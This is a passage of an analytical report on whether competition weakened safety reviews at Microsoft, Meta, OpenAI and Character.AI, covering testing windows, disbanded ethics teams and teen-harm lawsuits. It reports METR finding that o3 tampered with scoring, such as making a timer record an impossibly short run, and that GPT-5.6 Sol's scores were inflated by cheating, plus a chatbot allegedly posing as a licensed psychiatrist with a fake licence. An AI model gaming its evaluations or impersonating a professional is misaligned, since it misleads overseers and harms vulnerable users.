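Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more serious allegation about the trial in India. He said in a June 2024 New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to the public there without the joint safety board's approval. He had been told that the board learned of the test only through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

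Later accounts contradict Shaw. According to a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which draws on insiders' accounts, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell OpenAI's directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, reports that Altman also told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

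Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 had run in Bing in India before the safety board reviewed it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports that the jury dismissed the case on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, because Musk had sued too late. The jury therefore never ruled on whether any of this happened.

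Another witness, OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, does not name the model, so this testimony cannot confirm the story about India. It does suggest that people at OpenAI thought they could bypass the board.

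Microsoft probably tested GPT-4 in India without approval, since the accounts agree on the main point and only Microsoft denied it. Shaw may still have been right about some of the tests. Parakhin said that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year, which would mean since early 2022, before OpenAI had finished training GPT-4. Some Indian users could therefore have used an older model, and others GPT-4.

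ChatGPT probably did not cause the lapse, because OpenAI released it only at the end of the month in which Windows Central places the public test. Rivalry with Google may have contributed, but nobody has produced a document showing that it did. The Bing team may also have seen a trial in one country as a routine test of a search feature rather than a deployment that had to go to the board. A rule that covers only what engineers recognise as a release would miss such a test even without competition.

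### The ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team worked with designers to apply the company's AI principles to particular products. A separate group, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote the general rules. A former member of the ethics and society team told Platformer that colleagues often could not see how those rules applied to their work, and that the team's job was to show them.

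Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. In October 2022 the company cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. In a meeting, a recording of which Platformer obtained, John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, said the reason was "very very high" pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models into customers' hands "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm Microsoft's products could do to society. "I don't think I will," he answered, because the pressures remained the same. On 6 March 2023 he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

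The recording is good evidence that executives' demand for speed led to the October cut. Layoffs are a weak explanation, because Microsoft didn't announce its 10,000 job losses until January 2023, and transferring people to other teams saves little money. However, Montgomery named no competitor in the passages Platformer published, and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. The pressure in October came from Microsoft's wish to exploit its investment in OpenAI. This was still competition, since the investment was meant to close a gap with Google, but Microsoft had chosen to start it.

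The reasons for the final cut in March are harder to separate. Microsoft attributed its layoffs to the economic downturn and "changing customer priorities", while Nadella promised to keep hiring in strategic areas, according to IBTimes' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs* (2023). Some of the dismissed employees thought the company had lost interest in long-term questions because it wanted to release AI products before its rivals. Both explanations are plausible, but the need to cut costs does not explain why Microsoft chose this team, since seven salaries were a negligible expense for the company.

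Microsoft's defence also deserves some weight. The company said that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles, both in the Office of Responsible AI and in product teams, and that its overall spending on this work was rising. Platformer counted three groups still doing the work. Montgomery argued that the team was "evolving" by moving its expertise into product groups. Reviewers who sit with the engineers can find problems earlier, but they also report to managers whose job is to launch products.

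In its last large project, in 2022, the team examined Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's image generator. The team found that a prompt containing an artist's name and a medium produced pictures "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". In a memo, it proposed that Microsoft block the names of living artists and suggested a marketplace where people who searched for an artist could buy that artist's work. Employees said that Microsoft adopted neither idea before launching the tool in a few countries in October, the month it shrank the team. Microsoft said that it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns, which it could have done without adopting either proposal.

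In March 2023, the month the team ceased to exist, Sam Schillace, another Microsoft technology executive, made the case for speed in an internal email seen by The New York Times. He wrote that it was an "absolutely fatal error in this moment" to worry about things that Microsoft could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term "just because they got started first", and that the difference can be a matter of weeks.

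Few company documents contain such an explicit argument for giving up caution to gain a first-mover advantage. But Schillace wrote this one after the Bing launch, so it cannot have caused that launch, and it is one executive's opinion, not an instruction to reviewers. His argument also fits faults like Sydney's behaviour, which Microsoft could fix by shortening conversations, better than it fits disinformation, which the company could not take back once people had read it. Google's recovery in search after its late start does not suggest that a few weeks decided the contest.

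### Galactica and the memos at Meta

Meta was not consistently cautious before ChatGPT. It questioned its staff about risks even before they published research, yet it left its chatbot Blenderbot online after the bot made racist comments in August 2022. On 15 November, two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and textbooks to summarise research and write articles. Scientists found that its summaries were inaccurate and sometimes biased, and Meta took the demo down after three days.

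No rival had forced Meta to release Galactica, and any language model of the time was likely to have the same fault. The case is evidence that large companies did not always review their systems thoroughly even before ChatGPT. In 2022, Meta could still withdraw a faulty system quickly because the public could use it only through Meta's own website.

By January 2023, Meta employees were circulating memos in which they called for faster approval and linked the demand for speed to the excitement over ChatGPT. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, neither confirmed nor denied a change. She told The Washington Post, in a report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the company was "always keeping an eye on making sure we have efficient review processes", but that its priority was to make the right decisions. The memos came from employees, and only one person described them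 to the newspaper, so they are much weaker evidence than Google's slides or Montgomery's recorded words, which came from people with the authority to change the process.

### The release and leak of LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models for researchers. It gave approved applicants the models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, under a non-commercial licence. Within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to copy. By mid-March someone had used the leaked model to build a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, and people were asking it racist questions, according to a news item that Platformer listed.

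The LLaMA leak shows the limits of staged release. Microsoft could shorten everyone's conversations with Bing in a day because the model ran on its own computers. Meta could not change or recall copies of LLaMA on other people's computers, so only the review it did before sharing the weights counted. It had screened applicants, but one person passing on the files is enough to defeat screening.

There is little evidence that ChatGPT caused this release. Meta had shared an earlier language model, OPT, with researchers on similar terms in May 2022, so LLaMA continued an existing practice. Competitive pressure is a more plausible explanation for Llama 2. In July 2023 Meta stopped screening applicants and let almost anyone download the new model and use it commercially. Giving away a good model takes customers from companies that charge for theirs. But Meta also argued that open release lets more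 people find and fix faults, as many researchers had believed long before this competition began.

### Reviewers move, and software takes over

Meta began breaking up its ethics groups before ChatGPT was released. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which had examined the potential harms of new products. Meta then cut 13% of its workforce, and by March 2023 it was planning further layoffs that could be as large. That month the Financial Times reported that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had reduced their responsible AI teams. Fortune (2023) noted that technology companies had laid off more than 300,000 people since 2022. Because the layoffs were so large, smaller review teams are poor evidence of competitive pressure unless other evidence links the two.

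In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had split up a separate Responsible AI team. Most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said that it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that these employees would keep supporting that work across the company. Competition may have been a reason for the move, since the generative AI group was Meta's answer to products like ChatGPT. But Meta had been reorganising constantly for a year, and there is no recording or memo like Microsoft's in which Meta gives speed as the reason.

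In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), NPR reported from internal documents that Meta wanted to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, human reviewers examined new features before launch and could require changes. In the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists risks and the requirements the team must meet. The team then confirms that it has met them. A person reviews the project if it raises new risks or if the team asks for a review.

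Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the decisions its systems made. This defence is reasonable up to a point. Most changes to a social network are small, so 90% of the assessments may carry much less than 90% of the risk. Reviewers who no longer read hundreds of routine forms could spend more time on important projects. The plan also applied to assessments of features in Meta's apps, not to tests of its most powerful models for dangerous capabilities.

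An AI system deciding whether a project is low-risk can judge only what the product team enters in the questionnaire, whereas a human reviewer can ask questions that are not on the form. The product team also wants to launch, which may

 affect its answers. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are hard to consider low-risk. Former employees told NPR that features would reach users faster and with less scrutiny.

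NPR named growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI and other companies as one factor in the change. This is the reporters' analysis, which is less direct evidence than an executive's instruction would be. Cost is an equally good explanation, because software is cheaper than reviewers and Zuckerberg had made AI central to his efficiency drive in 2023. Politics may also have contributed. In January 2025, Meta had ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its hate speech rules for reasons that had little to do with AI start-ups. OpenAI's success probably gave Meta one more reason to automate review, which it already had grounds to do.

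### The delayed Muse model

Meta replaced its Llama line with a family of models called Muse in 2026. Zuckerberg disclosed in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay put Meta at a competitive disadvantage, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all releasing new models that autumn. It is the clearest sign in Meta's recent history that safety concerns could still delay a launch.

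The evidence that Meta delayed a model for safety reasons comes from its chief executive, who cited the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown. An example of a company restraining itself helped his argument. A company can also delay a model because it is not good enough to compete, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applied unless Meta publishes what its testers found and what it changed before release.

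## OpenAI: testing windows from six months to days

OpenAI cut its testing windows from about six months for GPT-4 to a few days for some o3 testers. It had little business to protect when it released ChatGPT in 2022, but by April 2025, when it released o3, it was a $300 billion company, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" because Google was catching up.

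Some of these figures are for the time OpenAI spent on internal tests for catastrophic risks, and others are for the time one outside group had access. Testing time did fall, but comparing six months directly with a few days exaggerates the decline.

### GPT-4 and the six-month benchmark

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Testers had up to six months to evaluate it, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report that Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* summarises. One person familiar with the work said that testers found dangerous capabilities only after two months. Testers with a week would presumably have missed them. The capabilities may have been hard to find, which would support long testing windows in general. But the testers may instead have been slow because hardly anyone in 2022 had practice in looking, in which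 case the example is weaker evidence for long windows.

The dates roughly fit the six months. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by the blogger miclchen, quotes OpenAI's statement that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. Miclchen compiled the list with an AI model's help and only spot-checked it, but it gives the original wording for each entry. OpenAI's president says the company also finished training the model in August 2022.

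However, users had access to GPT-4 before its six-month testing window, OpenAI's longest, was over. Microsoft put the model into Bing in February 2023 and had probably tried it in India the previous November.

### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, under which it tests for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons. The Washington Post reported in July 2024, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that evaluators squeezed these tests into a single week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and one insider complained to the Post that the company had planned it before knowing whether the model was safe.

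A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed the one-week testing window. He said the team had enough time to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team had told itself afterwards not to do it again. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future. Because both sides accept the figure, it is the best confirmed testing window of any OpenAI model.

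The representative also said that in April he had agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then its technology chief. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

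The party invitations are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI had fixed the date but not the version, so it would have had something to celebrate either way. The plan was weaker after the tests, because the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reads the risk scores and advises OpenAI's leaders, might not have time to notice that the fallback was needed. The team had warned the group that it would have little time to analyse the scores.

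Testing also extended beyond that week. According to the dates that miclchen quotes, outside red teamers had versions of GPT-4o from early March, about ten weeks before the launch. Those ten weeks are the fairer comparison with the six or seven months for GPT-4, because the Preparedness Framework did not exist when OpenAI tested the earlier model. The drop is still large, but some of it is easy to defend, since OpenAI could reuse its safety work on GPT-4 and held back some of the new multimedia features for further testing. Outsiders could not judge this at the time, because OpenAI did not publish its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) until 8 August, almost three months after the model came out.

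### The resignations of 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on preventing existential risks from much more advanced AI. OpenAI announced Sutskever's resignation the day after it launched GPT-4o. Leike resigned the same week and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then dispersed the team's members among other departments. Altman replied to Leike that "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it", a line that now appears in lawsuits against OpenAI, including Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

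Only Leike's resignation provides much evidence about safety testing, although people often cite it together with Sutskever's. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and stayed away from the company after Altman returned, so GPT-4o is very unlikely to be why he left. Leike wrote that the problem had grown "over the past years", so he was not complaining about a single launch. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives the fuller quotation.

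William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, later described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left three months before GPT-4o came out, so his account covers earlier work. If he is right, the squeezed week of testing for GPT-4o was not an isolated lapse.

Leike and Saunders blamed product deadlines in these statements and did not mention rivals. But Felstead quotes another safety researcher, who left some months later, warning that even if one lab wants to develop AI responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up", which "pushes all to speed up". This is an insider's good description of a race to the bottom, but it doesn't link any particular test to a particular competitor.

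Much of the remaining evidence is anonymous because confidentiality agreements limit what staff can disclose. In June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from these agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT running on GPT-4o. The parents' main claims are that the product was defective and that OpenAI was negligent, but they also allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to beat Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. According to PPC Land, the parents allege in the complaint that the new date was one day before Google launched a competing Gemini model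 and that the change compressed months of planned evaluation into seven days. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told TIME the same thing.

An OpenAI representative confirmed the one-week test in 2024, but nobody at the company has confirmed that Google was the reason for the date, and the Washington Post's sources did not say so in its report. The timing fits, but a company can also upstage a competitor's event without moving its own launch.

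The family's lawyers had apparently identified only Altman among those who made the decision. The defendants in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* include ten unnamed employees who allegedly overrode recommendations to delay and ten unnamed investors who allegedly pressed for an earlier launch to meet financial or competitive goals.

A longer version of that week's tests probably would not have protected Adam Raine. The evaluators were looking for catastrophic dangers, while the danger to him lay in long conversations with a user in distress. The complaint attributes that danger largely to design decisions. It says that on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced a refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and that it loosened its rules again in February 2025. The rush to launch GPT-4o cannot explain the second change, but it may matter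 for the first, because five days is very little time to find out how a new instruction works with vulnerable people.

OpenAI declined to comment on the specifics of the case but said it continually refines its systems to improve safety, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. The Raines have asked for a jury trial, and their claim about the testing remains unproven. Other plaintiffs repeated the claim in June 2026, for example in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). These suits add little evidence because they quote the same remark about the party that an insider made to The Washington Post two years earlier.

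### o3 and the report of April 2025

OpenAI had promised more time for testing after GPT-4o. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate the company's latest models, with some testers getting less than a week. The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One person testing o3 said that the work had been more thorough when the technology was less important, and called the new pace "reckless".

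The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Google, Meta and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Windows Central also mentions DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. These accounts do not connect the date of o3 with any single launch, and the tester who called the pace reckless gave a slightly different reason, greater demand for the models. Demand and rivalry are hard to separate because customers who have to wait can go to a competitor. But eager customers would also tempt a company without competitors to hurry.

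The published record partly contradicts "just days". METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could become catastrophically dangerous, worked on o3 and a smaller related model for 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card for the models. METR's own figure was three weeks. Both the newspaper's account and METR's could be true, since METR may have received the model earlier than the people who spoke to the newspaper. Even so, METR said it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

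OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests and could therefore finish sooner. Johannes Heidecke, who ran its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Following OpenAI's own framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and decided that o3 did not reach the "High" risk threshold in any of the three areas that OpenAI tracks.

That last point deserves less weight than the others because OpenAI writes its own framework and can change it. Its o3 model was the first released under a revised version, which allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system.

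### What a short window can miss

Fine-tuning tests are the clearest example of work that takes time. Evaluators fine-tune a model by training it further on a narrow set of examples, for instance from biology, to find out how much help a determined person could get from it. Ordinary questions may not reveal this. The tests are slow and expensive because they require special data and outside experts.

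OpenAI had committed to running such tests, but according to the Financial Times it had run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, an earlier small model, OpenAI mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no results for newer models. OpenAI responded that no standard requires these tests and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

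There is a case for giving fine-tuning tests a lower priority when a model runs on OpenAI's computers, because outsiders have limited means of retraining it, whereas anyone can retrain a model whose weights are free to download. Before OpenAI released its own downloadable models, gpt-oss, it did fine-tune them to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve, and it described the work as resource-intensive. But the difference in access does not show that OpenAI had found a faster way to do these tests.

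Evaluators may also be testing a different version from the one released. Developers often give them a checkpoint, a snapshot of a model still in training, then keep changing the model. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that releasing a model different from the one tested was bad practice, while OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to what it launched. METR examined earlier checkpoints of o3, although OpenAI says outside assessors also received the final candidates. Testing checkpoints lets evaluators start sooner, but it becomes a problem if nobody has time to repeat the important tests on the final version, particularly if the late changes were meant to make the model more capable.

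Hurried evaluators are also likely to underestimate a model's abilities. METR tested o3 only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. In a test for dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

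Finally, somebody has to read the record of what the model did. METR found that o3 sometimes cheated. In one set of 24 experiments on speeding up a program, the model successfully tampered with the scoring five times, for example by making the timer record an impossibly short run.

The problem had grown by June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete half of the time, based on how long they take people. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither number robust. Automated tests can produce such a score quickly, but people then have to work out whether it reflects the model's ability.

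### A longer window, then a code red

OpenAI gave METR four weeks with its next major model, GPT-5, before releasing it on 7 August 2025, according to METR's report. That is about 20 working days, the minimum that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, recommends for most evaluations of serious risks. Google, Anthropic and xAI were competing as hard as ever that summer, so competition evidently does not shorten every testing window.

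Google released Gemini 3 in November. Altman responded at the start of December with an internal memo declaring a code red, and postponed projects such as advertising so that staff could concentrate on ChatGPT. Goldman (2025) noted that this reversed the situation of three years earlier, when Google had declared a code red over ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

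Journalists and OpenAI disagree about why GPT-5.2 came out when it did. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December and moved it forward because of competitors. In Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025), Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came that week. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) quotes executives as saying that they had worked on the model for "many months".

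These accounts can be reconciled, since OpenAI could have spent months building GPT-5.2 and still have brought its launch forward by a week or two. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reports that some employees wanted to delay the launch to develop the model further, which may have had nothing to do with safety.

Simo also said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that it has followed its safety protocols. The company gave selected customers, such as Notion and Zoom, the model for several weeks, but they were checking how well it did their work. Because it is not known how long the safety evaluators had, GPT-5.2 is poor evidence that competition shortened a safety test, though it is decent evidence that competition can move a launch date.

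Altman may have been too alarmed by Gemini 3. It hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*, and he expected to end the code red in January. Google also seems to have overestimated the threat from ChatGPT.

### The windows side by side

The table adds several releases for which outside testers gave dates. "None named" in the last column means that the accounts cited here do not link the release to a particular rival launch.

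| Model and release | Testing window | Source and kind of evidence | Rival launch said to have set the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | Unnamed insiders in the Financial Times, relayed by Windows Central | None named |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for catastrophic-risk tests; about ten weeks for outside red teamers | Insiders and an OpenAI representative in Sun Journal; system card dates in miclchen | Google's Gemini launch a day later, according to lawsuits |
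| o1-preview, September 2024 | 6 days for METR | METR's dates in miclchen | None named |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days for METR, on an earlier checkpoint | Statement by METR | None named |
| o3, April 2025 | "Just days" for some; 15 days for METR | Eight insiders in the Financial Times, relayed by *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*; system card by OpenAI | None in particular; Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek as competitors |
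| GPT-5, August 2025 | Four weeks for METR | Report by METR | None named |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks for METR | METR's dates in miclchen | None named |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Not known; several weeks for customers | OpenAI executives in Kahn | Gemini 3, which OpenAI denies |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days for SecureBio, which tests biological risks | System card dates in miclchen | None named |
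| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not known | None | None named |

METR's windows are the most comparable figures, because the same organisation did similar work each time. In order, they lasted 6 days, 7 days, about 15 days, four weeks and two weeks. They did not shrink steadily, and the shortest came in 2024 and early 2025. Access before launch is not the same as working time, and METR's figures don't measure how long OpenAI's own staff had for testing.

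The figure for GPT-6 Astra is missing, though Astra would be the best test of whether OpenAI still gives evaluators more time with a more dangerous model. OpenAI paused some training on safety grounds in the summer of 2026, but that doesn't show how long evaluators then had with the finished model.

### Less care or faster tools

Better tools explain part of the drop in testing time since GPT-4. In 2022 outside experts questioned that model largely by hand, and OpenAI had no standard set of tests for dangerous capabilities. By November 2025 METR could automatically test a model on 170 tasks and compare its results with those of earlier models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also only a small improvement on GPT-5, so two weeks may well have been enough to test it.

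OpenAI's release pace also helps explain the shorter tests, since a company that releases a new version nearly every month cannot test each one for half a year. But OpenAI chose that pace, probably in part because of its competitors.

METR also learned more per day than before, because OpenAI shared more with it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR received assurances about how OpenAI had trained the model, which it assumed were true without verifying them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the final version, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and reports of incidents inside the company. Two weeks with that access are probably more useful than two months of asking a model questions. But the arrangement depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The company's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

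However, faster tools do not explain why OpenAI left out a fine-tuning test, why its own team regretted the GPT-4o schedule, or why a tester of o3 thought that earlier models had been tested more thoroughly. Most likely, OpenAI became quicker at testing but also shortened the windows in 2024 and early 2025 by more than its tools justified. It then gave METR noticeably more time with GPT-5. Competition probably contributed to the shortening, given what the Financial Times' sources said, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the shortening itself.

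OpenAI has data that would largely settle whether its shorter testing windows reflect better tools or less care. For each model, it could publish the tests it planned, the tests it ran, the hours people spent on them, and the checkpoint they used. If the list of tests stayed the same while the hours fell, the tools had improved. If tests disappeared from the list, OpenAI had become less careful, unless it could show that something better had replaced them. The dates on which testers found serious faults would also help, because a window was too short if testers were still finding new ones on the last day.

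OpenAI could also check its main defence by running its current automated tests on the original GPT-4 from 2022. That defence would be much stronger if the tests found within a few days the dangerous capabilities that people took two months to discover.

Determining what role rivals played would require other records, namely each model's launch calendar, with every date change and the reason for it. OpenAI has no obvious motive to publish these records, but the Raines' lawyers can ask a court to order the company to hand over those for GPT-4o.

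## Smaller developers: Character.AI, DeepSeek and xAI

DeepSeek and xAI, two of the rivals that reportedly made OpenAI hurry in early 2025, were both founded in 2023. Character.AI was slightly older but far smaller than Google, where its founders had worked. All three companies launched products with little published safety work. Only DeepSeek's launch led a larger competitor to publicly promise earlier releases. Lack of money explains less of the missing safety work than one might expect.

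### Character.AI's young users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021, after Google refused to release the chatbot that became LaMDA. De Freitas later criticised Google's slow pace in an interview with Axios, NBC Bay Area reported. Their app opened to the public in September 2022. Anyone could use it to create a chatbot with a personality, often a fictional character's, and talk to chatbots that other people had made. By March 2023, investors valued the company at more than $1 billion although it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

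Of Character.AI's more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million had a declared age below 18, according to a court filing by a group of US states described in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). The real share may be higher, since a child can enter any birth year. Active users spent an average of two hours a day on the platform.

A companion app is harder to review before release than a search chatbot. Users write the characters, so no reviewer can see them all in advance, and some harm develops over months of conversation with one user. But the developer can still decide whether children may use the app, how long they may use it, and what happens when someone mentions self-harm.

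Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that year after forming a deep attachment to the app's chatbots. She alleged that the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and did not respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Other families then sued, some alleging that the chatbots had exposed their children to sexual material.

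Character.AI introduced most of its protections for minors after the first suit. At about the time Garcia filed it, the company added a pop-up that directed users who typed certain phrases to a crisis line. Over the following year it introduced a separate version for under-18s and a tool that gave parents some information about their children's use. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then, according to MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies*. It also promised age checks that combined its own software with outside services. A spokesperson said that the company had invested a great deal in safety, "especially for a startup".

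This sequence suggests that the review before release was limited, because time limits and age checks were not new ideas in 2022. It is much weaker evidence that competition was the reason. Character.AI attributed the 2025 ban to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, and a month before the ban the Federal Trade Commission had ordered it and six other companies to explain how they protected minors. No comparable evidence connects the original lack of safeguards to a rival, and the founders had wanted to release a chatbot for years before they had any competitors of their own.

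In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms. The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026) pointed out that the settlements may prevent courts from ruling on whether companies are liable for what their chatbots write. A trial would probably also have revealed what Character.AI had tested before launch.

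Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month as the settlements, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and supplied a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In December it announced that a new company backed by a venture fund had won the auction for the app by bidding $24.7 million in cash, or about $32 million with other considerations, as CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported. The sale still needed a judge's approval.

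The sale excludes the accounts of under-18s, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The states had formally objected to the sale of users' data on 20 November, before that statement. They pointed out that users had disclosed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts in their chats, and argued that the contract did not oblige the buyer to honour the existing privacy policies or deletion requests after the sale, Infobae reported.

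### What Google gained from the 2024 deal

The app therefore gave Character.AI no lasting first-mover advantage. The company's technology and researchers were worth far more. Google had already rehired Shazeer and De Freitas and licensed some of the technology in August 2024, in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* reported that the licence was non-exclusive and that most of the staff stayed to run the app.

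Microsoft had recently made a similar deal with the start-up Inflection, and Amazon had made one with Adept. After its own deal, Character.AI planned to rely more on other developers' freely available models and focus on adapting them, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*.

Under the licence, Google got the technology and the people who understood it best, while Character.AI kept the app and the job of making it safe. Buying the whole company would also have given Google the app, its under-age users and responsibility for what happened to them. Google had also avoided the risk of the early years. Its executives had refused to put Google's name on a chatbot in 2021, and Character.AI then spent almost two years learning from real users' conversations. Google could hire the founders back with that experience. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, and Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead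 Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* described him as a key figure in closing the gap with ChatGPT.

The arrangement did not fully protect Google. The families' lawyers argued that the founders had developed the underlying technology while working on LaMDA. Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing its model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims against Google go forward, and Google later joined the settlements.

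There is no good evidence that Google planned to have someone else take its risks. Its chief executive had asked both men to stay in 2021, and in 2024 Google probably just wanted Shazeer back. But whatever Google intended, an incumbent that can rehire its former engineers loses less by keeping its own review strict, because a start-up will test the product on the public in the meantime. The founders also have less reason to spend money on the app's long-term safety if they can expect to leave it.

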